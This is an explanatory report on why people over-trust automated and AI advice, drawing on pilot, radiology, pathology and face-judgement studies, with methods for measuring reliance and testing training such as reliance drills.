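# Why people over-trust automated advice, and what training does about it

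## Over-reliance on automated advice and the shortcuts behind it

Automated advice is a recommendation, alert or answer from a machine that a person may accept or reject, such as a cockpit warning or a chatbot's diagnosis. People often follow such advice when it is wrong, sometimes with the evidence against it in plain view. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to discount conflicting evidence. They described it among pilots in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since found it among doctors.

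In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each image, the radiologist chose a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for describing and grading findings in breast images. Doctors use this category, which is not a diagnosis, to decide what happens next. The system's suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of its suggestions for the next 40 were wrong.

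The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The 11 with moderate experience did so 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and the five very experienced radiologists 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. The more experienced radiologists were also less swayed by suggestions that were too high. On a score for that kind of bias, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

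The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions, while the radiologists believed they were using a new product, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Simulation let the researchers fix the number of errors in advance, but it makes the result harder to apply to a clinic. A real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment can't show whether radiologists would then have better grounds for trusting it or be even less ready for the rare mistake.

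The study also had no baseline of readings made without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Some of the twelve images may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have misread a few of them even without AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel, both with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. False suggestions therefore change what people report, at least among novices. It is less clear whether long experience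 protects readers, since it did in this small study but only partly in the mammography experiment.

### What the terms mean

Automation bias is a tendency. The terms below describe the particular errors and habits that a trainer needs to tell apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Doing the wrong thing because the machine advised it | A crew shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning |
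| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | A gauge enters its red zone, no alert appears, and the pilot does nothing |
| Complacency | Too little monitoring of a machine that is usually right | A pilot stops scanning the gauges because the alerts have been right all day |
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | A radiologist adopts one of the twelve wrong BI-RADS categories |
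| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | A radiologist overrules a correct BI-RADS category |
| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | A radiologist keeps the correct categories and overrules the twelve wrong ones |

Commission and omission errors need different remedies. Learning to double-check every alert helps a pilot catch false alerts, but it doesn't help when a problem triggers no alert. The equivalent in mammography is a cancer that the AI fails to mark. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tested this with ten readers. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI suggestions missed the cancer.

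Complacency overlaps with automation bias and is easily confused with it. Complacency concerns how much a person checks, so a complacent pilot never looks at the gauge. Another pilot may show automation bias by reading the gauge correctly, seeing that it contradicts the alert, and trusting the alert anyway. Only the complacent pilot would gain much from a reminder to look.

"Over-reliance" describes an outcome, whatever its cause. Someone who follows wrong advice with no way of knowing it is wrong has over-relied on it in this sense, but has not shown a bias.

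Under-reliance gets less attention, though it appears in the same mammography data. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists still rejected it and chose a wrong category in roughly one case in five. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, from five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Training can push people from one to the other.

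### The cockpit studies

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which electronic displays replace many separate dials. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so the definition includes a cause and excludes errors with other causes, such as a pilot missing an event purely from exhaustion.

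The pilots flew simulated flights with built-in opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers also held the pilots accountable for their performance to see whether this would make them more careful, but it had no significant effect. When Mosier and colleagues later looked at the data, they found that pilots who reported holding themselves accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of assigned groups, because careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable.

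When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. Evaluations of training that rely on interviews about why people trusted a machine may therefore record similar false memories.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots acted against a rule they later endorsed. Before the flights, the pilots were reminded that the cockpit offered five other indications of an engine fire. When the crew-alerting display then announced a fire that did not exist, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. The article does not give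 the number of pilots.

Professional experience did not reliably prevent over-reliance either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) warns against general claims about expertise and cites a finding from the 1998 pilot study that the more experienced pilots made more omission errors.

A simulator study of pilots leaves open whether automation caused a pilot to miss an unannounced event, because the pilot might have missed it in an old-fashioned cockpit too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, therefore compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

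Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which demanded constant attention. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events in all. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always accurate, but that the aid was not always accurate.

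The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The scoring was lenient, since any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one of these students made no such commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

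The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which makes it 59%. The 65% may be a slip, since it matches the rate of commission errors. Later accounts of the experiment are worth checking on this point.

Skitka and colleagues found that students with the aid were less vigilant than students without it, but gave more correct responses overall. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they averaged 83.03 correct responses, against 71.85 for students without it. Over all 100 events, they averaged 88.67, against 83.68. The students were therefore better off with the aid than without it, though they would have done better still if they had read the gauges before following its advice.

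### Two shortcuts

One explanation for why they did not read the gauges is the preference for mental ease, the tendency to choose whatever takes the least thinking. Comparing an instruction with a gauge takes a little effort each time, while pressing the button that the aid recommends takes almost none. "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," Skitka and colleagues wrote, as quoted in Aviation Today. This shortcut can produce both kinds of error, because a person may accept an alert without checking it or stop looking for problems when there is no alert. People differ in how much they mind the effort of thinking. Psychologists measure part of that difference as need for cognition, the trait of seeking out and enjoying effortful thinking.

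Another explanation is need for closure, the wish for a definite answer and the dislike of uncertainty. Psychologists measure it as a trait, but situations such as deadlines can also induce it in people who would otherwise take their time. Once the screen shows a BI-RADS category, the radiologist has a definite answer, and checking it would mean reopening the question. A radiologist with a full waiting room may concentrate intensely on every image and still settle too early on the first answer available. Training that urges people to think harder is aimed at effort and may not reduce this hurry to settle.

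### Rival explanations

Over-reliance may also come from lapses of attention rather than from either shortcut. The students in the flight experiment had a joystick in one hand and a moving target to follow, and a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. AuntMinnie reported that radiologists looked less often and for less time at cancers that the AI had missed. Their attention could have slipped, or they could have been saving effort, and eye movements alone are not enough to tell which.

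People may also believe that the machine is better than they are. Aviation Today compared the computer to an authority figure whom people obey because they assume it knows more. The article added that a pilot who has not been following events closely doubts his own grasp of the situation before he doubts the software. In the flight experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But Skitka also found that the aided students on average underrated the aid. They estimated that it was about 81% reliable in giving notice of events, when it was 94% reliable. Belief in a perfect machine cannot fully explain over-reliance if people expect more failures than they get and still follow the wrong instructions.

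Another possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with the computer. People put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat a computer as one more member of the team. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors and more commission errors. However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may partly have been explaining what they had already done. In the RSNA release, Dratsch proposed making users feel accountable for their own decisions as one safeguard against automation bias. This needs care in how it is done, because accountability imposed by the researchers changed little for the pilots in the 1998 study.

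These explanations are compatible, and several may apply to the same person, but they call for different training. Someone who is saving effort may need a reason to check the advice or a rule that requires it. People who believe the machine knows better need to learn where it fails, and urging them to be vigilant probably won't help.

### When following is sensible

Following automated advice is not always a sign of over-reliance. If an adviser is right more often than the person it advises, and the person can't tell when it is wrong, following it every time is the best policy available. Good automated advice also has benefits. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the reading workload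 by about 44%.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 28 of the suggestions for a set of 40 mammograms were right, so a reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the average accuracies hold within that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying. No clinic could adopt copying as a rule, since all twelve errors would go through. But the less experienced readers lost points both by accepting wrong suggestions and by overruling right ones, and training that only lowered their trust would reduce the first kind of error while increasing the second.

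The fault, then, is failing to tell when not to follow the advice. The flight experiment is a clear example because the students could check the advice against on-screen gauges that they knew were always accurate. Radiologists reading mammograms have a harder task, because their evidence against a wrong suggestion is their own reading of an ambiguous image. A person who lacks the skill to judge a case alone will not gain it by being more suspicious of the advice.

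### Four kinds of training

Bias training is one of four ways trainers can try to improve people's judgement about automated advice. It teaches people how mental shortcuts mislead them and has them practise countering those shortcuts. For example, a radiologist would learn that people reading scans tend to shift their assessments towards the category shown on the screen, and that she will too. Trainers hope that people who can recognise this influence will resist it.

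Error-exposure training teaches through experience rather than theory. Trainees work with advice that is sometimes wrong and afterwards learn which advice was wrong. By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten practice images on which the system made no errors, which is unlikely to have made them more watchful.

AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. A radiologist, for example, might learn which kinds of image the software tends to get wrong. Unlike bias training, which could be identical for two different products, AI literacy training would have to change if the products failed in different places.

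Trainees can learn a checking routine by rehearsing a fixed sequence, such as reading the gauge before answering the alert, until it becomes habit. Their beliefs about themselves or the machine matter less as long as they follow the steps. Some routines include cognitive forcing, a step that makes a person think before accepting advice. For example, a radiologist might record her own category for a scan before seeing the software's suggestion. Designers can also build this step into the software by withholding the suggestion until she has answered, which makes the training partly a change to the tool.

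Whichever of these a trainer chooses, the improvement has to last after the course ends (retention) and carry over to other tasks and settings (transfer). A pilot who catches false fire warnings on the day of the training may not catch them six months later, or may still trust the fuel computer without checking it.

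## Measuring over-reliance and testing a training against it

To find out whether a training reduces over-reliance, a trainer has to know what the machine advised in each case, what the right answer was and what the person decided. It also helps to know what the person thought before seeing the advice.

Suppose a trainee has to decide whether each of 50 scans shows a tumour. She writes down her own answer, looks at the software's answer and then gives a final one. The software is right about 40 scans and wrong about 10.

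| | First answer already matched the advice | Switched to the advice | Kept her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 28 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Advice wrong | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

### Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

The most direct measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows. The trainee's final answer matched the software's on 6 of the 10 scans that the software got wrong, or 60%. The equivalent measure of under-reliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects. The trainee rejected 4 of 40 correct suggestions, or 10%. A trainer needs both figures, because someone who rejected every suggestion would score a perfect 0% for over-reliance.

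Some researchers instead divide the number of wrong suggestions accepted by the total number of cases. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most common measure. The trainee's over-reliance would then be 6 of 50, or 12%. If the software made half as many mistakes and she still accepted 60% of them, that figure would drop to 6% even though her behaviour hadn't changed.

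Overall agreement with the advice is a poor measure of over-reliance, though people often use it as a target. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a widely accepted standard that people should follow a system about as often as it is right. They object that people also have to know when to follow it. Someone who follows 80%-accurate advice on 80 of 100 two-option cases, picked at random, will on average get 64 right by following good advice and 4 right by rejecting bad advice. That total of 68 is lower than the 80 he would average by always following the advice.

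Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, which some participants believed was from AI and others believed was from people. On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong.

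Over-reliance may not explain all of those 17.3 faces, or 43%, because people also misjudge faces without guidance. In an earlier study, people without it were right 67% of the time. At that rate, participants would have made the same mistake as the wrong guidance on about 13 of the 40 faces even without seeing it. The guidance would then account for about four extra errors. It would also have prevented three or four errors on the other faces, which fits the participants' overall accuracy of 66%.

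Even this estimate depends on the baseline. Pearson and colleagues chose faces of moderate difficulty, and they list average accuracies of about 72% for those faces in the earlier study. If 72% is the right baseline, the guidance caused about six errors and prevented only one or two. A group randomly assigned to judge the same faces without guidance would have shown which baseline was right.

People's reports of their own reliance are even less dependable. Participants who said they had read the guidance but not used it agreed with it on 43.5 of the 80 faces, not much more than the 40 or so expected from someone who ignored it completely. But participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 49.7 faces, when always following it would have meant agreeing on all 80.

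Confidence is no better a guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Questionnaires about trust have a related weakness because they measure an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, as Raees and Papangelis explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). For example, a nurse may have to use a system she distrusts, while a doctor may trust one because it usually agrees with him.

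Agreement with a machine's advice also doesn't show that people agreed because it came from a machine. Participants in the face experiment agreed with the supposed AI on 48.4 faces on average and with the supposed human advisers on 46.9, a difference that was not significant. A training aimed at people's beliefs about computers might do little if they would follow a colleague just as readily.

### Switching from a first answer

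Recording a person's first answer removes much of this uncertainty. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where that answer differs from the AI's. The switch rate is the share of those cases where the person changes to the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the switch rate when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance is the rate of not switching when it is right.

The trainee's first answer differed from the software's on 19 scans, and she switched on 11 of them (58%). By this measure, her over-reliance is 43% (3 of 7) and her under-reliance is 33% (4 of 12). The direct measures gave 60% and 10% for the same person and scans. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no agreement on which measures to use, so it is unsafe to compare percentages from two studies without checking what each one counted.

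The trainee made eight helpful switches and three harmful ones. Her accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but that rise alone doesn't show that she changed three correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the software's answer. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In one experiment the review describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Such a small difference could mean that almost nobody changed their mind, or that helpful and harmful changes cancelled out.

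Recording a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that it may itself reduce over-reliance and, when used alone, can produce under-reliance. People may therefore look more careful in the test than they are at work, where the advice appears at once. Comparing trained and untrained people is still fair if both groups record first answers, but the training may have less over-reliance left to reduce.

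Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reduced this problem by separating the two answers by two weeks. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI's predictions on screen. Laboratories need such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value.

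They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side but the second estimate and the AI's prediction were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct AI prediction moved the expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is not comparable with the trainee's 43%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have caused such an error.

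The experts never made a second estimate without AI. An expert who estimates 27% today might estimate 24% two weeks later without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation. A control group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

### Weight of advice and anchoring

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

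weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

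Rosbach and colleagues mainly used a version that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. This version doesn't show whether the estimate moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who first estimates 20% and then sees a prediction of 40% scores 0.25 whether the final estimate is 25% or 10%.

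Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. The pathology experts' normalised weight averaged 0.51, and their estimates improved. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with AI.

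The researchers also used weighting to study anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen, even if it is irrelevant. They fitted a statistical model that treated each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the prediction 0.44.

Anchoring in this sense measures how far an estimate moves towards the AI's prediction, while automation bias counts decisions that went wrong. Suppose the true value is 30%, the decision threshold is 25%, and the AI predicts 15%. One pathologist moves from 39% to 31%, and another from 27% to 23%. Both have moved a third of the way towards the prediction, but only the second has crossed the threshold and counts as a case of automation bias.

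The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same change in conditions. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted 19 cases of automation bias in each set of 280 assessments, with and without the countdown, so someone who had only counted switches would have concluded that it made no difference. But the average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. In the cases of automation bias, the final estimates were also further from the truth with the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure about the size of these errors.

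A trainer has to separate good advice from bad to judge whether the pull does harm. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have discounted poor advice but not ignored it. However, part of the gap could have arisen without the experts judging the advice at all. If a first estimate is far off, a second look often brings it closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate prediction, even if the expert ignores the AI.

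### Discriminability and response bias

A person who follows less wrong advice after training may have learned to recognise it, or may just have become more suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these two changes. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, measures how readily they follow advice of either kind:

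d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The trainee followed 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which gives z values of 1.28 and 0.25. Her d′ is therefore 1.03 and her c is −0.77. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell right advice from wrong, and a d′ of 3 would be close to perfect. Her negative c means she leans towards following advice. If a training only made her more suspicious, c would rise and d′ would stay at about 1.

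The same formulas can measure how well people distinguish tumours from healthy tissue, so it is important to check which distinction a study measured. Pearson and colleagues report an average d′ of 0.90 and an average c of −0.28, which they interpret as an ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones and a tendency to answer "real". But they define a hit as a correct answer when the guidance was right, and a false alarm as an incorrect answer when the guidance was wrong. With only two possible answers, a hit means the person followed right guidance and a false alarm means they followed wrong guidance.

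The agreement counts given earlier produce a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26, very close to the reported values, so the bias was probably towards the guidance and not towards "real". Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI had a lower d′. If so, they may have been worse at telling when the guidance was wrong, which is more relevant to training than a weakness at recognising synthetic faces.

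### When more caution causes more errors

Suppose a training cuts the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 40%, but raises the share of right advice that they reject from 5% to 9%. The training reduces total errors only if the advice is wrong often enough, as a count of errors in 1,000 cases shows.

| Accuracy of the advice | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
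| 90% | 60 from wrong advice + 45 from rejecting right advice = 105 | 40 + 81 = 121 |
| 70% | 180 + 35 = 215 | 120 + 63 = 183 |

With advice that is 90% accurate, the training prevents 20 errors and causes 36. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice at that accuracy, so a small rise in how often people reject right advice outweighs a large fall in how often they follow wrong advice. With advice that is 70% accurate, the training prevents 60 errors and causes 28.

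The break-even point is the accuracy at which the two effects cancel out:

break-even accuracy = fall in wrong advice followed / (fall in wrong advice followed + rise in right advice rejected)

Here, the training increases the total number of errors if the advice's accuracy is above 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or about 83%.

In this example, people become a little better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rises from 1.39 to 1.59) but much less ready to follow advice (c rises from −0.95 to −0.54). When the advice is right 90% of the time, the loss of readiness lowers their accuracy more than the better judgement raises it. If a trial reported only d′, the training would look like a success.

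The calculation assumes that people who reject wrong advice give the right answer and that people who reject right advice give a wrong one. This holds when only two answers are possible. With more options, such as the BI-RADS categories in mammography, a person may reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong answer. If only half of the extra rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer, the break-even point would fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 71%.

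It also assumes that the software is equally trustworthy whatever it says, which is often untrue. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance can be a form of base rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something is to begin with. Consider software that flags 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. It is 90% accurate overall. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged scan really has one:

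0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

When the software flags nothing, it is right 99.9% of the time, so more caution about these all-clears would cause errors. More caution about the flags would prevent many errors, so a trainer should do the break-even calculation separately for flags and all-clears.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If rejecting a correct flag means missing a tumour, and this is ten times as bad as accepting a false flag, the rise in wrongly rejected flags should count ten times as much. The break-even point for the flags then falls from 83% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%.

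### What a fair test needs

A fair test randomly assigns people to the training or to an untrained group. If people choose whether to take the course, those who sign up may be the ones who already check the advice. Without an untrained group, researchers can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of practice, since people may get better at the task by taking the test twice. Some trials of AI literacy training have this weakness. Ideally, the untrained group spends the same amount of time on an unrelated course.

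A test should mix right and wrong advice in about the proportion that people will meet at work. Researchers often include far more wrong advice than that, because they need enough of it to measure over-reliance. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 28 of 40 suggestions (70%) were right. The assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were 71% and 64% accurate, and the guidance in the face experiment was right half of the time. All of these rates are below the 83% break-even point in the example, so the training in that example would reduce errors in each of these settings. In a workplace where the advice is 95% accurate, the same training would raise errors from about 78 to 106 per 1,000.

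The wrong advice should also resemble the real tool's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Planted mistakes give the researcher more control, but they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Realistic mistakes matter especially for chatbots, because fluent, assured language may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Sánchez raises this concern but notes that the studies in the review did not test it directly.

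If trainees use the real tool, the tester should record the advice it gives each of them. In the thyroid experiment, the software's accuracy varied from 40% to 100% between operators, although they all scanned the same patients. How an operator held the probe and which view they chose could change the image the software received. A trainee might therefore follow wrong advice less often than a colleague only because the tool gave them less of it.

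To check retention and transfer, the tester should repeat the test weeks or months later and include at least one task the trainees have not practised. Otherwise trainees may pass only because the lesson is fresh or because they remember which warnings were false.

The instructions shouldn't hint that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. People who expect planted errors will look for them, so the test will measure how well they find errors when they try. In ordinary work, people often miss errors because they aren't looking for them. Pearson and colleagues told participants only that the guidance might be useful, and revealed afterwards that they had made it up. This is harder to arrange after a training, because trainees who have just spent an hour on misleading automated advice can guess that the test contains some. Holding the test later and making it look different from the course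 makes the link less obvious.

Who takes the test also matters. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Training that works on students who cannot judge a scan for themselves may work differently on radiologists.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that untrained people follow 60% of wrong advice, and a trainer wants to be able to detect a fall to 45%. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. If each person meets one case of wrong advice, the number of people needed in each group is:

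(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Most workplaces could not provide 340 people for a trial, but fewer are needed if each person judges several cases. Six cases from one person give less information than six cases from six people, because someone who accepts one piece of wrong advice is likely to accept others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, six cases each reduce the number of people needed per group from 170 to 170 × (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3) / 6, or about 71. With twelve cases each, the number is still about 61.

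If the advice is right a realistic 90% of the time, each person must judge 60 cases to see six where it is wrong. The trainer needs the other 54, where the advice is right, to measure under-reliance. Detecting a rise in rejected right advice from 5% to 9% would take about 200 people per group, assuming the same correlation. A trial with 71 per group would more likely than not miss that rise. Its organisers could then truthfully report a significant fall in over-reliance and no significant rise in under-reliance, even though the training increased the total number of errors.

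### Reliance drills

Trials measure a training's average effect, but an employer may want to know whether its own staff still notice mistakes. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing this by planting errors in the AI output that people use at work. They compare these "reliance drills" to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

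Hunter and colleagues use a narrower definition of over-reliance than the share of wrong advice followed. In their definition, people are over-reliant when they try to follow advice on a problem they would solve better on their own. The organiser of a drill therefore has to plant a significant but not obvious mistake that the employee could have avoided without help. After assessing the risks, the organiser runs the drill, checks that it has done no harm and corrects the people who missed the mistake. A first failure might lead only to a warning, and repeated failures to a course.

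In their example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it and immediately tells the doctor about the mistake. Doctors can suspend the drills when an email is urgent. For work such as nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

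The main appeal of these drills is realism, since people don't know when one is coming and the advice is otherwise as accurate as usual. But one drill is weak evidence about one person, because someone who accepts 60% of wrong advice will still pass it 40% of the time. A doctor who rewrote every draft from scratch would pass every drill, so an employer would also have to track how often staff reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could push staff into under-reliance, and they recommend a debriefing after each one. They also warn that drills could make employees anxious or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools.

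Hunter and colleagues proposed reliance drills but did not test them, and there appears to be no published test since. Laboratory experiments such as *Looks Fine to Me* have examined whether people notice faulty AI output, but not whether surprise checks at work make them better at noticing it.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with AI advice. A third would have the same AI advice, but would also see one or two planted errors and get feedback on them. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback, to show whether any benefit comes from the feedback. With three groups, 150 students would mean only 50 in each. Students would also answer all the questions within an hour, so the trial could not show whether the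 effect of the training lasts.

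## Recognising over-trust that comes from avoiding mental effort

A trainer who knows how often people follow wrong advice still has to find out why. One common reason is that people prefer to avoid mental effort. A nurse can accept a computer's suggested dose by pressing a button, but to check it she may have to find the patient's weight, look up the safe range for the drug and do a calculation.

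A run of correct advice makes the effort of checking harder to justify. If the nurse has checked fifty doses and found every one correct, she has done fifty calculations that changed nothing, and she will expect the same of the next one. Once she stops checking, she also stops finding errors, so the computer's record looks better to her than it is.

### Cognitive misers and easy reading

In the 1980s, the social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor popularised the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who think no harder than they have to. A cognitive miser may be able to do a calculation but prefer to avoid the effort.

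*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people avoid mental work simply because it takes effort. Participants repeatedly chose a card from one of two decks. Each card showed a coloured digit, and the colour determined whether they had to judge if the digit was odd or even, or if it was above or below five. In one deck the judgement changed on most cards, and in the other it usually stayed the same. Participants tended to prefer the deck with fewer changes, although the experimenters had not told them how the decks differed. No machine gave advice in this experiment, so it can't show how much over-reliance this preference for easier work causes.

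Fluency, the ease with which people take in information, has a separate effect on what they believe. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short factual statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Readers may be more likely to believe a chatbot's answer for the same reason when it is smoothly written. A reader misled by fluency doesn't suspect the answer is wrong, unlike someone avoiding effort, who may suspect it and still not look it up.

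### When skipping a check is reasonable

Skipping a check is not always a mistake. A check is worthwhile when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > effort of checking

The loss from an error and the effort of checking for it have to be measured in the same unit. Suppose software reads the amounts on invoices, and an accounts clerk can compare an amount with the original order in 5 minutes. A wrong payment takes 100 minutes to put right, and the clerk catches 60% of the errors she checks for. If 5% of the amounts are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes, so she should not check. She should check if 10% are wrong, because a check then saves 6 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5 / (0.6 × 100), or about 8.3%.

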